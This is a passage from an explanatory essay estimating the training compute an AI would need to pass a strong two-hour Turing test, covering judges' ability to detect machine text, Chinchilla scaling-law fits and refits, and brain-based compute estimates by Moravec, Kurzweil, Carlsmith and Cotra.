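The sequential test and Cao and Vempala's theorem both assume a judge who only reads. In a strong test, the judge also chooses what the witness writes about, so the average loss can greatly overstate how much text the judge needs. Suppose a model's reducible loss averages 0.001 nats per token, but all of it comes from the 1% of human text that covers, say, physical sensations or recent local events. The loss within that 1% is then 0.1 nats per token. A judge who reads at random needs about 2,300 tokens to reach 10-to-1 odds, while one who keeps the conversation on those subjects needs about 23.

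Barnett's post describes the ideal judge's average time as one that no method can beat, which is correct for a fixed stream of text. But a judge who asks questions can change the stream, and an ideal judge who knew exactly how the model differed from people would also know what to ask. The figure of 0.00115 is therefore the limit for an ideal judge who only reads, and one who also asks questions could require far better prediction. Real judges know much less about a model's weaknesses, though the informed judges of a strong test have had a chance to look for them. They can also type nonsense or set tasks that rarely occur in ordinary text, and the measured loss is almost useless for predicting how the machine will respond.

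Even ordinary conversation differs from the text used to fit the Chinchilla law, which was largely web pages. Commenters on Barnett's post pointed out that loss varies between kinds of text, that scaling laws probably do too, and that a model's average loss could keep falling without any improvement on the kind that matters. For example, a model might get better at predicting product listings without getting better at predicting casual chat. Barnett broadly agreed and said he had no data for scaling laws on more suitable text. He lists the "somewhat dubious interpretation" of loss among his method's weaknesses, and suggests that tests of what models can do may have to replace it.

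Measuring loss directly on the replies of human witnesses would be an improvement, but it would take many interviews. If the loss varies by about 2 nats from token to token, estimating the average to within 0.001 nats takes about 4 million tokens, or 2,000 two-hour interviews. Researchers would also need to know the entropy of such conversations to the same precision, but they can only estimate it.

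## Allowing for the limits of human judges

The limit of 0.00115 nats per token applies to an ideal judge. Human judges don't know the exact probabilities, so they need more text. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing the logarithm of every likelihood ratio by a constant, the slowdown factor s. In the "I burnt the toast" example, the ideal judge reached a total of 0.58, or odds of 1.8 to 1 that a machine was writing. A judge with s = 10 reaches 0.058, or odds of 1.06 to 1.

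Barnett and Besiroglu also describe an inattentive judge, who weighs evidence correctly but notices only a fraction of it. Someone checking whether a program made an image may look for visible flaws and miss everything else, although a single pixel could in theory be strong evidence. If this judge notices one in every s pieces of evidence, the evidence builds up on average as fast as it does for the slow judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the two models as interchangeable.

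The slow judge and the inattentive judge are interchangeable only on average. Dividing the total evidence by s never changes its sign, so a slow judge who has to decide after two hours gives the same verdict as the ideal judge, but with less confidence. If a slow judge with s = 53 kept reading until the odds seemed to be 10 to 1, the true odds would be 10^53 to 1. People make many more mistakes than those odds imply because they miss things, so the calculations below use the inattentive judge, which is the more realistic model.

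In either model, the judge needs s times as much text, so a machine can afford s times the reducible loss:

reducible loss allowed = s × ln(odds) / tokens

For 10-to-1 odds and the 2,000 tokens of the running example, this gives:

| Slowdown factor | Share of the evidence noticed | Reducible loss allowed (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 100% | 0.00115 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.012 |
| 53 | 1.9% | 0.061 |
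| 290 | 0.34% | 0.33 |

### Two estimates of the factor

Epoch AI based its estimate of s on a poll of its own staff. It uses a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch calls s perhaps the most subjective number in its model, because there was no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise machine text.

The upper part of this range has the odd implication that GPT-4, released in 2023, could already avoid detection for two hours by a judge who only reads. Liu puts GPT-4's reducible loss at about 0.14 nats per token, which is within the limit if s is above about 120. Epoch's distribution gives that a probability of roughly 30%.

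Liu's own estimate of s is much lower. He derives it from "Human or Not?", the two-minute online game:

1. He counts 30 to 50 tokens from each player in a typical game.
2. Players were right in 60% to 70% of games. He treats this as odds of 6 to 4 up to 7 to 3, whose logarithms are 0.41 and 0.85.
3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token.
4. An ideal judge would gain 0.14 nats per token against GPT-4, so s is between 0.14/0.03 and 0.14/0.01, or about 5 to 14.

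Without the rounding in step 3, the upper end is 17. Liu's range would allow a reducible loss of 0.006 to 0.016 in the running example.

The figure of 0.14 is a weak point. Liu obtains it by putting an estimate of GPT-4's training compute into the Chinchilla law, but the game also used models from AI21 Labs and Cohere, whose losses are unknown. Even a correct figure would only describe how well GPT-4 predicts ordinary text, whereas the bots in the game wrote in character. Jannai and colleagues give the example of a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never uses capital letters. If such text differed from human chat by 0.28 nats per token, s would be twice as high.

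The players were also untrained volunteers who could set their own goals. They were right 60% of the time about bots, 73% about people, and 68% overall. These percentages imply that about 40% of the partners were bots, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time. Liu's calculation assumes an even split between bots and people.

Finally, the game had a time limit instead of a stopping rule, which undermines step 2. When players are right 60% of the time, some finish with odds favouring the wrong answer, which pulls the average below 6-to-4 in favour of the truth. Under the normal approximation used earlier for the ideal judge, 60% accuracy means an average of only 0.13 nats in favour of the truth, and 70% means 0.55. Keeping Liu's other assumptions, s is then between 8 and 55. Averaging the players' accuracy on bots and on people gives 66.5%, which narrows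 the range to about 12 to 19. This is close to Liu's answer, but it still depends on the borrowed loss.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

In Appendix B of their report, Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring s directly. Volunteers read a text by either a person or a model, pressing a key to reveal each new word, and stop when they are 90% sure of the source. The experimenters reward them for speed and for good calibration, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Once the volunteers have had plenty of practice, their average reading length divided by that of an ideal judge gives s. Repeating the experiment with different models would test Barnett and Besiroglu's prediction that s is constant.

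Liu doubts that anyone can calculate the ideal judge's side of the comparison, because it requires the probability that a person would write a given text. A plausible phrase may never appear in the reference texts, and the usual statistical corrections for this get complicated. He suggests using two language models as the sources, perhaps the same model at two randomness settings, because their probabilities are known exactly. Volunteers would pay a little play money for each new character and then bet on the source. This would solve the mathematical problem, but people have a lifetime's experience of human writing and none of telling one model setting from another, so the resulting s might not apply to a Turing test.

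Nobody appears to have published results from either experiment. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) uses a proper stopping rule, but its judge is a program that examines a series of whole texts instead of single words.

The closest study with human readers is *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019), from the time of OpenAI's GPT-2. Readers saw the first 16 tokens of a text and guessed whether a machine had written it, then guessed again as the length repeatedly doubled, up to a maximum of 192 tokens. Untrained online workers were right about half the time even at full length. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group reached 71%, and the best of them 85% or more. Everyone read to the end, so the study shows how accuracy grows with length but not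 when a judge would have chosen to stop.

It also provides evidence that s is not constant. Ippolito and colleagues generated the machine texts in three ways and trained a program to detect each kind. In one method, top-k sampling, the model chooses only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The students were right about 64% of these texts, and the program was right about 88%. By the normal approximation, the program used about 11 times as much evidence as the students. When the model could choose any token, the ratio was only about 2. Top-k text contains few of the strange words that readers notice, but it overuses common words, which programs can count. A developer who wants to fool human judges can therefore raise s by changing how the model picks its words, even though this makes the text easier for an ideal judge to identify.

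### Who the judge is

Most people are poor at recognising machine text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine writing. For readers who cannot tell the two apart, s is infinite. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, apparently from fatigue, which could also affect judges in a two-hour interview.

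Knowing the subject does little to help judges tell machine text from human text. In one study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers judged academic excerpts and recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a model's mental-health advice from an expert's.

Experience with language models matters much more, at least when people use them for writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by models. Each machine article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. In the first round of 60 articles, four readers with little such experience identified 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for machine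 articles. One reader who edited model output every day was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. On average, these five experts identified 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

By the normal approximation, the experts noticed at least fifty times as much evidence per article as the other readers, even allowing for the small sample. That difference is bigger than the one between the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's poll. If the articles had the same reducible loss that Liu assumes for GPT-4, the experts' s was at most about 36. Since the judges in a strong test are informed, this makes the lower half of Epoch's range look more plausible than the upper half.

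An expert's accuracy can still change from one model to the next. One of the five identified between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in each of the first three rounds, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against OpenAI's o1-pro, the same reader identified 5 of 30. When o1-pro was instructed to write more like a person, the reader missed all 30, having come to treat informal language as a sign of human writing. The other four experts still identified between 87% and 100% of those articles.

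Feedback can improve a judge. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw a series of paired texts and chose the human one in each pair. Those who were told the right answer after each pair became more accurate and better calibrated. Those who weren't told made the most errors when they felt most confident. A novice who stops at "90% sure" may therefore be right much less than 90% of the time, so the practice in the Appendix B experiment is essential.

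### Evidence that points the wrong way

Real judges misread evidence, unlike the slow judge and the inattentive judge. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a Turing test in Finland, found that judges relied most on their least accurate strategies. Judging a witness by its language made a correct verdict less likely, while asking about the witness's sense of self helped somewhat. Similarly, in "Human or Not?", players recognised bots 55% of the time in the 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, compared with 60% overall. Many players took mistakes as a sign of a person, but the designers had told some bots to make them. Players did better in conversations about geopolitical conflicts, where they recognised 68% of the bots.

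A judge who takes evidence of a machine as evidence of a human, or the reverse, becomes more confident in the wrong answer as they read more text, so no positive value of s can describe that judge. With such a judge, the machine could pass with a higher loss than any row of the table allows. Judges who have studied the model should make this error less often.

### Software as the judge

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, compared human judges with software on the same conversations. They took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. From each pair, the software had to pick out the conversation with the person. The most accurate was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, at 89%. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. The strongest language models came in between, while several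 weaker ones did worse than the human judges. The two best language models and the human judges were all much less accurate when the machine was playing its slang-using persona:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Under the normal approximation, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 13 times as much evidence as the human judges when the machines had no persona. An ideal judge would use at least as much as Claude, so s was at least about 13 for these laypeople. With the persona, the human judges did worse than chance, so s has no meaningful value.

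GPTZero was about as accurate with the persona as without it, but it recognised the rule-based chatbot ELIZA in only 59% of games, while both language models recognised it every time. Each judge misses a different part of the evidence, so a panel that combined them would have a lower s than any of them alone. The language models are newer than the witnesses they judged and may have seen similar output in training, which could have made them more accurate.

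Hager and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise steadily with conversation length. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that evidence accumulates token by token, because the original judges could end a game as soon as they had decided, so the shorter transcripts may include the easier cases. There were also few very long transcripts.

Language models have become much better judges since 2024. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a single document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI wrote it. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On a larger set of documents averaging about 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The texts were reviews, essays, news and fiction,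 not chat by a model playing a part, so the figures may not carry over to a Turing test. If they did, a judge with such a program would have an s much closer to 1, and allowing the program in a strong test could cut the permitted loss from 0.012 nats per token, the limit for s = 10, to nearly 0.001.

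## From prediction error to training compute

In the running example, a machine's reducible loss can be at most 0.012 nats per token if the judge's slowdown factor s is 10, and at most 0.061 if s is 53. A scaling law converts these limits into FLOP. The Direct Approach uses the law derived in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and then built a larger model, Chinchilla, to test their predictions.

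### The lowest loss for a given budget

The fitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other, because training compute C is about 6ND, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the developer can afford. To find the best split, substitute C/6N for D and set the derivative with respect to N to zero:

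0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N ≈ 1.34 × (C/6)^0.45 and D ≈ 0.74 × (C/6)^0.55

Putting these back into the law makes both terms proportional to 1/C^0.154, where 0.154 is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). Their sum is the formula that Liu uses:

reducible loss ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

Epoch AI gives 306 instead of 406.4 in the description of its interactive model, apparently by mistake. Using 306 would cut every compute requirement below by more than half.

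### What a longer conversation costs

Combining this formula with the loss that a human judge allows gives the training compute directly:

training compute ≈ (1070 × tokens / (s × ln(odds)))^6.5

The exponent of 6.5 (1/0.154) makes the estimate extremely sensitive to everything inside the brackets. Doubling the length of the conversation multiplies the compute by 2^6.5, or about 90, which Liu rounds to 100. Halving the amount of text the judge needs has the same effect. With s = 10 and 10-to-1 odds, Liu calculates that GPT-4 would last about 170 tokens, or 150 words. The running example is about 12 times as long, so it takes about ten million times GPT-4's compute.

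The compute needed rises this steeply because the exponents in the law are small. Hoffmann and colleagues note that simple theoretical cases suggest values of about 0.5 for both exponents, and they encourage developers to look for methods that raise the exponents. If both were 0.5, doubling the length of the conversation would take only 16 times the compute.

For 2,000 tokens and 10-to-1 odds, the 2022 law gives:

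| Slowdown factor | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 6 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^17 |
| 53 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 290 | 6 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^11 |

The compute in the last row is only about a tenth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, which is another sign that 290 is too high for an informed judge. At s = 10, the model would need about 3,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and 100,000 times as much text. All these figures are effective compute, based on 2022 methods.

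### The 2024 refit

Barnett and Besiroglu later helped to correct the law their own method depends on. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. The 2022 parameters fitted these runs badly. Much of the mismatch came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed.

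Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and minimising this under the same constraint gives a reducible loss of about 2700/C^0.178. Doubling the conversation then takes about 49 times the compute. The requirement for the running example falls to about 10^30 FLOP for s = 10, 10^26 for s = 53 and 9 × 10^21 for s = 290.

The refit is the better summary of DeepMind's experiments. It implies that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and that its two other methods of analysis recommended. The 2022 fit implies about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that the 2022 paper's error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs.

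But the refit is still not precise enough to estimate the compute required for a strong Turing test. Reading the loss from a colour scale is accurate only to about 0.01 nats, nearly the whole allowance for s = 10. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five small training runs with unusually high losses, all with very few training tokens for their model size. Including them raises E to 1.89, changes the other constants, and lowers the requirement for s = 10 again, by a factor of more than ten, to about 10^29 FLOP.

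### Where the floor lies

For a training run the size of GPT-4's, the refit predicts a higher total loss than the 2022 law, 1.90 nats per token instead of 1.83. It still implies that imitating people takes less compute, because it also estimates a higher irreducible loss, which would put GPT-4 only 0.08 nats above the irreducible loss instead of 0.14. At s = 10, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 140. The steeper exponent accounts for a factor of about 9, and GPT-4's smaller distance from the irreducible loss accounts for the remaining factor of about 15.

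The two values of E differ by 0.12 nats, almost as much as the reducible loss that Liu estimates for GPT-4. If the refit describes real models correctly but the true entropy of human text is 1.69, a judge with s = 10 would identify even the largest such model within about 190 tokens. The refit's standard error for E, 0.03 nats, is itself more than twice the allowance at s = 10.

Later work has not determined the floor precisely. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Its best reference model, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. At 4.5 bytes per token, the average that Liu found for English, the floor is about 1.85 nats per token, close to the refit. However, the models saw at most 512 bytes of text at a time, and a model with so little context has a higher floor than one that can read a whole interview.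 The paper also uses Kimi-K2-Base's own loss as an alternative floor, which is 0.14 nats per token higher, a difference of about twelve times the allowance at s = 10.

This difficulty arises because, in general, an estimate of the irreducible loss becomes reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 small training runs each. The fits agree well near the data and extrapolate successfully across one order of magnitude, but their estimates of the irreducible loss vary widely. In the running example with s = 10, the 2022 law has to hold for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and the answer depends on exactly where the curve flattens.

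### Sensitivity to the exponent

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in the exponent also widen the forecast, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. An error that changes the predicted reducible loss by 10% over one order of magnitude changes it by more than a factor of two over eight orders of magnitude. With a power of 6.5 relating reducible loss to compute, a twofold error in the loss becomes a 90-fold error in compute.

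Epoch AI allows for this by giving each exponent a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. At s = 10, raising both exponents by one standard deviation and changing nothing else lowers the requirement to 8 × 10^27 FLOP, while lowering both raises it to 4 × 10^38. That range is probably too wide, because varying the exponents alone includes many curves that don't fit DeepMind's own training runs. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out, the floor, the exponent and the constant in front are linked, since a fit with a different exponent needs different constants to pass through the same data. In the refit, for example, the data exponent is larger than the 2022 value, but the constant B is five times as large.

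Other experiments give a different exponent. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that reducible loss falls with compute to the power of about 0.1, so doubling the length of a conversation would take about 1,000 times the compute. If GPT-4 has a reducible loss of 0.14 and loss keeps falling at this rate, the running example needs about 10^36 FLOP at s = 10. This result deserves less weight than the Chinchilla fits because it comes from much smaller runs, the largest using about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend in the best achievable loss bent slightly as models grew, so projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones.

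### Published answers, mostly for scientific papers

The published estimates concern a longer text than a two-hour conversation. To estimate when AI will transform the economy, Barnett and Epoch AI take as their target a scientific paper that an expert cannot tell from human work. Epoch AI puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. Its model uses a range of lengths from a staff poll, with a median of about 21,000 tokens and an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. Under the 2022 law, a text of 21,000 tokens takes about four million times as much compute as the running example, so these estimates do not give the compute required for a Turing test.

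Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI is 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considers 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound. He arrived at this using a chart he made with Besiroglu, which plots the length of text a model can write coherently against its training compute, with a separate line for each of several slowdown factors. The reader chooses a slowdown factor by judging how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a factor between 10 and 50, then follow those lines to the length of a scientific paper to find the training compute required.

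The formula above reproduces Barnett's range. For 5,600 tokens, it gives 4 × 10^30 FLOP at s = 50 and 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP at s = 10. With the refit, it gives 5 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^32 FLOP. The method of choosing s is doubtful because it relies on how long a model stays coherent, and a judge can often recognise coherent text as machine-written. The true s may therefore be lower, and the compute requirement higher.

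Epoch AI combines its distributions for text length, slowdown factor and scaling law into a single distribution of compute requirements, and then adjusts it twice. One adjustment reflects the fact that existing training runs have not produced transformative AI, although the initial distribution puts some probability on requirements that they already met. A failure at 10^25 FLOP is also some evidence against a requirement of 2 × 10^25, so the adjustment lowers the probability of requirements above 10^25 too, instead of only deleting those below it. Epoch AI assumes that if the requirement is T, developers who train models with C FLOP achieve transformative AI at an average rate of (C/T)^0.3 per year. It then counts eight years of unsuccessful runs at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, this cuts the weight on a requirement of 10^25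 to about a fifth of its initial value, but leaves 95% of the weight on 10^30. The exponent of 0.3 only controls how smooth the adjustment is, and Barnett and Besiroglu admit that they know of no principled way to make the adjustment.

The other adjustment is needed because the Direct Approach gives only a soft upper bound, since competence may take less compute than imitation. Epoch AI multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10^25 by five sevenths, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. It doesn't derive this fraction, which reflects a judgment that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

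Neither adjustment carries over easily to a strong Turing test. Clearly, no AI has transformed the economy, but the fact that none has passed a two-hour test means little unless someone has tested the best models. The five-sevenths rescaling is even harder to justify, because a machine that reasons well but not like a human still has to pass for one. Training a model specifically for conversation could reduce the compute needed to pass, but Epoch AI's fraction was not meant to measure that.

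In *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for the future of AI, ran an older version of Epoch AI's program with both sets of parameters. The refit lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The older program makes somewhat different assumptions from the interactive model, so the size of the change is more informative than either figure.

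Liu's estimate of 200 years of global GDP is also for a scientific paper. He assumes a length of 4,000 words, 27 times the 150 words that GPT-4 could sustain, which requires about 2 × 10^9 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the larger model would cost $2 × 10^16. Under the same assumptions, the refit gives a multiple of only about seven million, which lowers the cost to less than one year of global GDP. That is nearly 300 times less than Liu's estimate but still more than anyone could spend on a training run, so his practical conclusion holds at 2023 prices.

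### The form of the law and the text behind it

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the Chinchilla law's recommended split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens holds up when the inputs to the analysis are altered. This does not settle the floor or the exponent on which the Turing-test estimate depends. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, warns that choices of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them.

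The formula may need changing. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, so the benefit of more text does not depend on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact. On one large set of training runs, it predicts larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. The advantage almost disappears for the most distant predictions, although it is large again when both formulas are fitted to a sparser selection of runs. The new formula may improve forecasts for the next generation of models, but the evidence that it would improve a forecast eight orders of magnitude away is much weaker.

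The exponent also depends on the text. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) explains scaling laws by assuming that models learn common patterns first and rare ones later. If the frequency of the pattern at rank r is proportional to 1/r^a, the theory predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/D^((a − 1)/a), where D is the amount of data, and the paper's experiments agree with this. An a of 1.39 would give Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28. Text with fewer rare patterns would have a larger a, and models would learn it faster. Conversation could have a larger or smaller a than web pages, since people repeat many stock phrases but also mention private details that appear nowhere else.

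Developers could also choose their training data better. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects training documents that resemble a set of benchmarks, fits the Chinchilla formula separately for each benchmark and selection method, and finds that matching the data to the task helps. A developer who wanted to pass a Turing test could similarly select text that resembles typed conversation, and might need less compute than the general law predicts. The gain is hard to extrapolate because there is far less conversational text than text in general.

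If developers ran short of suitable text, they would have to train on the same text repeatedly, which the original law does not cover. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) restates an extension of the law that covers repetition by replacing the numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers, so that a repeated token counts for less than a new one. If developers ran out of new text before reaching the 10^17 tokens in the table above, the compute requirement at s = 10 would therefore be higher than the table shows.

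DeepMind's training data contained web pages, books, news, computer code and Wikipedia, but no separate collection of conversations. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' comparisons suggests that this matters. Chinchilla predicted all but two of the many kinds of text tested better than Jurassic-1, an older model from AI21 Labs trained with about half as much compute. The exceptions were mathematics exercises and a set of chat logs from technical support channels for the Ubuntu operating system. The chat logs were the material in the comparison most like a typed interview. A model with more compute and a lower loss on most text can therefore still be worse at predicting chat, although a single set of specialised chat logs is not enough to establish how loss on conversation scales.

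## Compute during the conversation, and estimates based on the brain

Long before scaling laws, researchers used the brain to estimate the hardware a human-like machine would need. People pass the Turing test using their brains, so a computer that does as much work per second as a brain should be fast enough to pass too, if it has the right program. This method estimates the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to run the machine during the conversation, but not the compute needed to train it.

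### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a piece of the nervous system that robot vision could already imitate. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, derived his estimate as follows:

1. About a million fibres carry signals from the retina, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. At ten images per second, this makes ten million detections per second.
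2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

His earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating 10^12 in the 1970s, by comparing switching in brains and circuits, and 10^13 in the mid-1980s, by scaling up from the retina by neuron count. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that change alone raised the estimate tenfold.

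Kurzweil, who took the machine's side in the Long Bets wager, counted connections instead. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, giving 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, a 2005 book appendix, uses 10^16 calculations per second for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that also simulates the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection. He regarded such hardware as "necessary but not sufficient", since someone also has to produce the software.

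AI Impacts (2015) found that published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of this disagreement comes from the level of detail they assume. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of brain emulation that their workshop considered most plausible. Those figures are for copying a brain, which is much more demanding than holding a conversation.

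### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough of these investigations is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. He gave a less than 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods for making these estimates.

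Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling each neuron's "decision" to fire takes about as much compute again, and he expects learning and other kinds of signalling to fit within the same range. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of the range mainly because he assumes 200 calculations per second, far above Carlsmith's firing rates.

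The functional method estimates the compute needed to imitate one part of the brain in software, then scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it also anticipates movement. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, starting from an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. His middle case assumes that truly human-level classification would take 100 times as much compute and occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls both assumptions "very made-up".

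The other two methods serve mainly as checks. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 conventional FLOP/s. A machine might need more than that, because the brain may not erase bits as a computer does. Comparing how fast brains and computers move information gives estimates from 10^14 FLOP/s or less to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not vet those figures.

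All four methods aim to estimate an amount of compute that would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but another design might need far fewer.

### From the brain's speed to training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate the training compute for a transformative AI. Her central estimate is that such a model runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the state of neural-network design in 2020. She assumed about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. Then

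training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

where the number of data points rises with the number of parameters. The seconds per data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, are roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can score what it did. The horizon is about one token for writing grammatical English, but it could be years for skills whose results take years to appear. Cotra named it as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median requirement is 10^31 FLOP for horizons of a second to 17 minutes, 3 × 10^34 for horizons of up to about 12 days, and 10^38 for those ranging from hours to decades.

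She considered three other comparisons. If a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but a horizon of years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Matching the computation in one human lifetime takes about 10^28 FLOP, after she adjusted for the fact that smaller training runs had not already succeeded. Matching all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution takes 10^41 FLOP.

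For a Turing test, the horizon depends on how the machine learns. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every token, or about once a second at human speed. Replacing the 32-second median of Cotra's short range with one second lowers her estimate from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If the model could learn only from the verdict at the end of each two-hour interview, the horizon would be 7,200 seconds and the requirement about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. The Direct Approach's figures for s = 10 fall between these two estimates, at 2 × 10^32 FLOP with the 2022 law and 10^30 with the refit. This is weak support, because the two estimates are nearly four orders of magnitude apart and Cotra was estimating compute for a different achievement.

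Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run at roughly the brain's speed. The main objection is that a differently built machine may not need that speed, as Carlsmith's bridge comparison suggests. Even if she is right about the speed, her estimates still range from 10^31 to 10^38, because they all assume 10^16 FLOP/s but use different horizons. Speed also doesn't determine the number of parameters. Cotra mentions that Deep Blue, the chess computer, did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters.

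### What a language model uses

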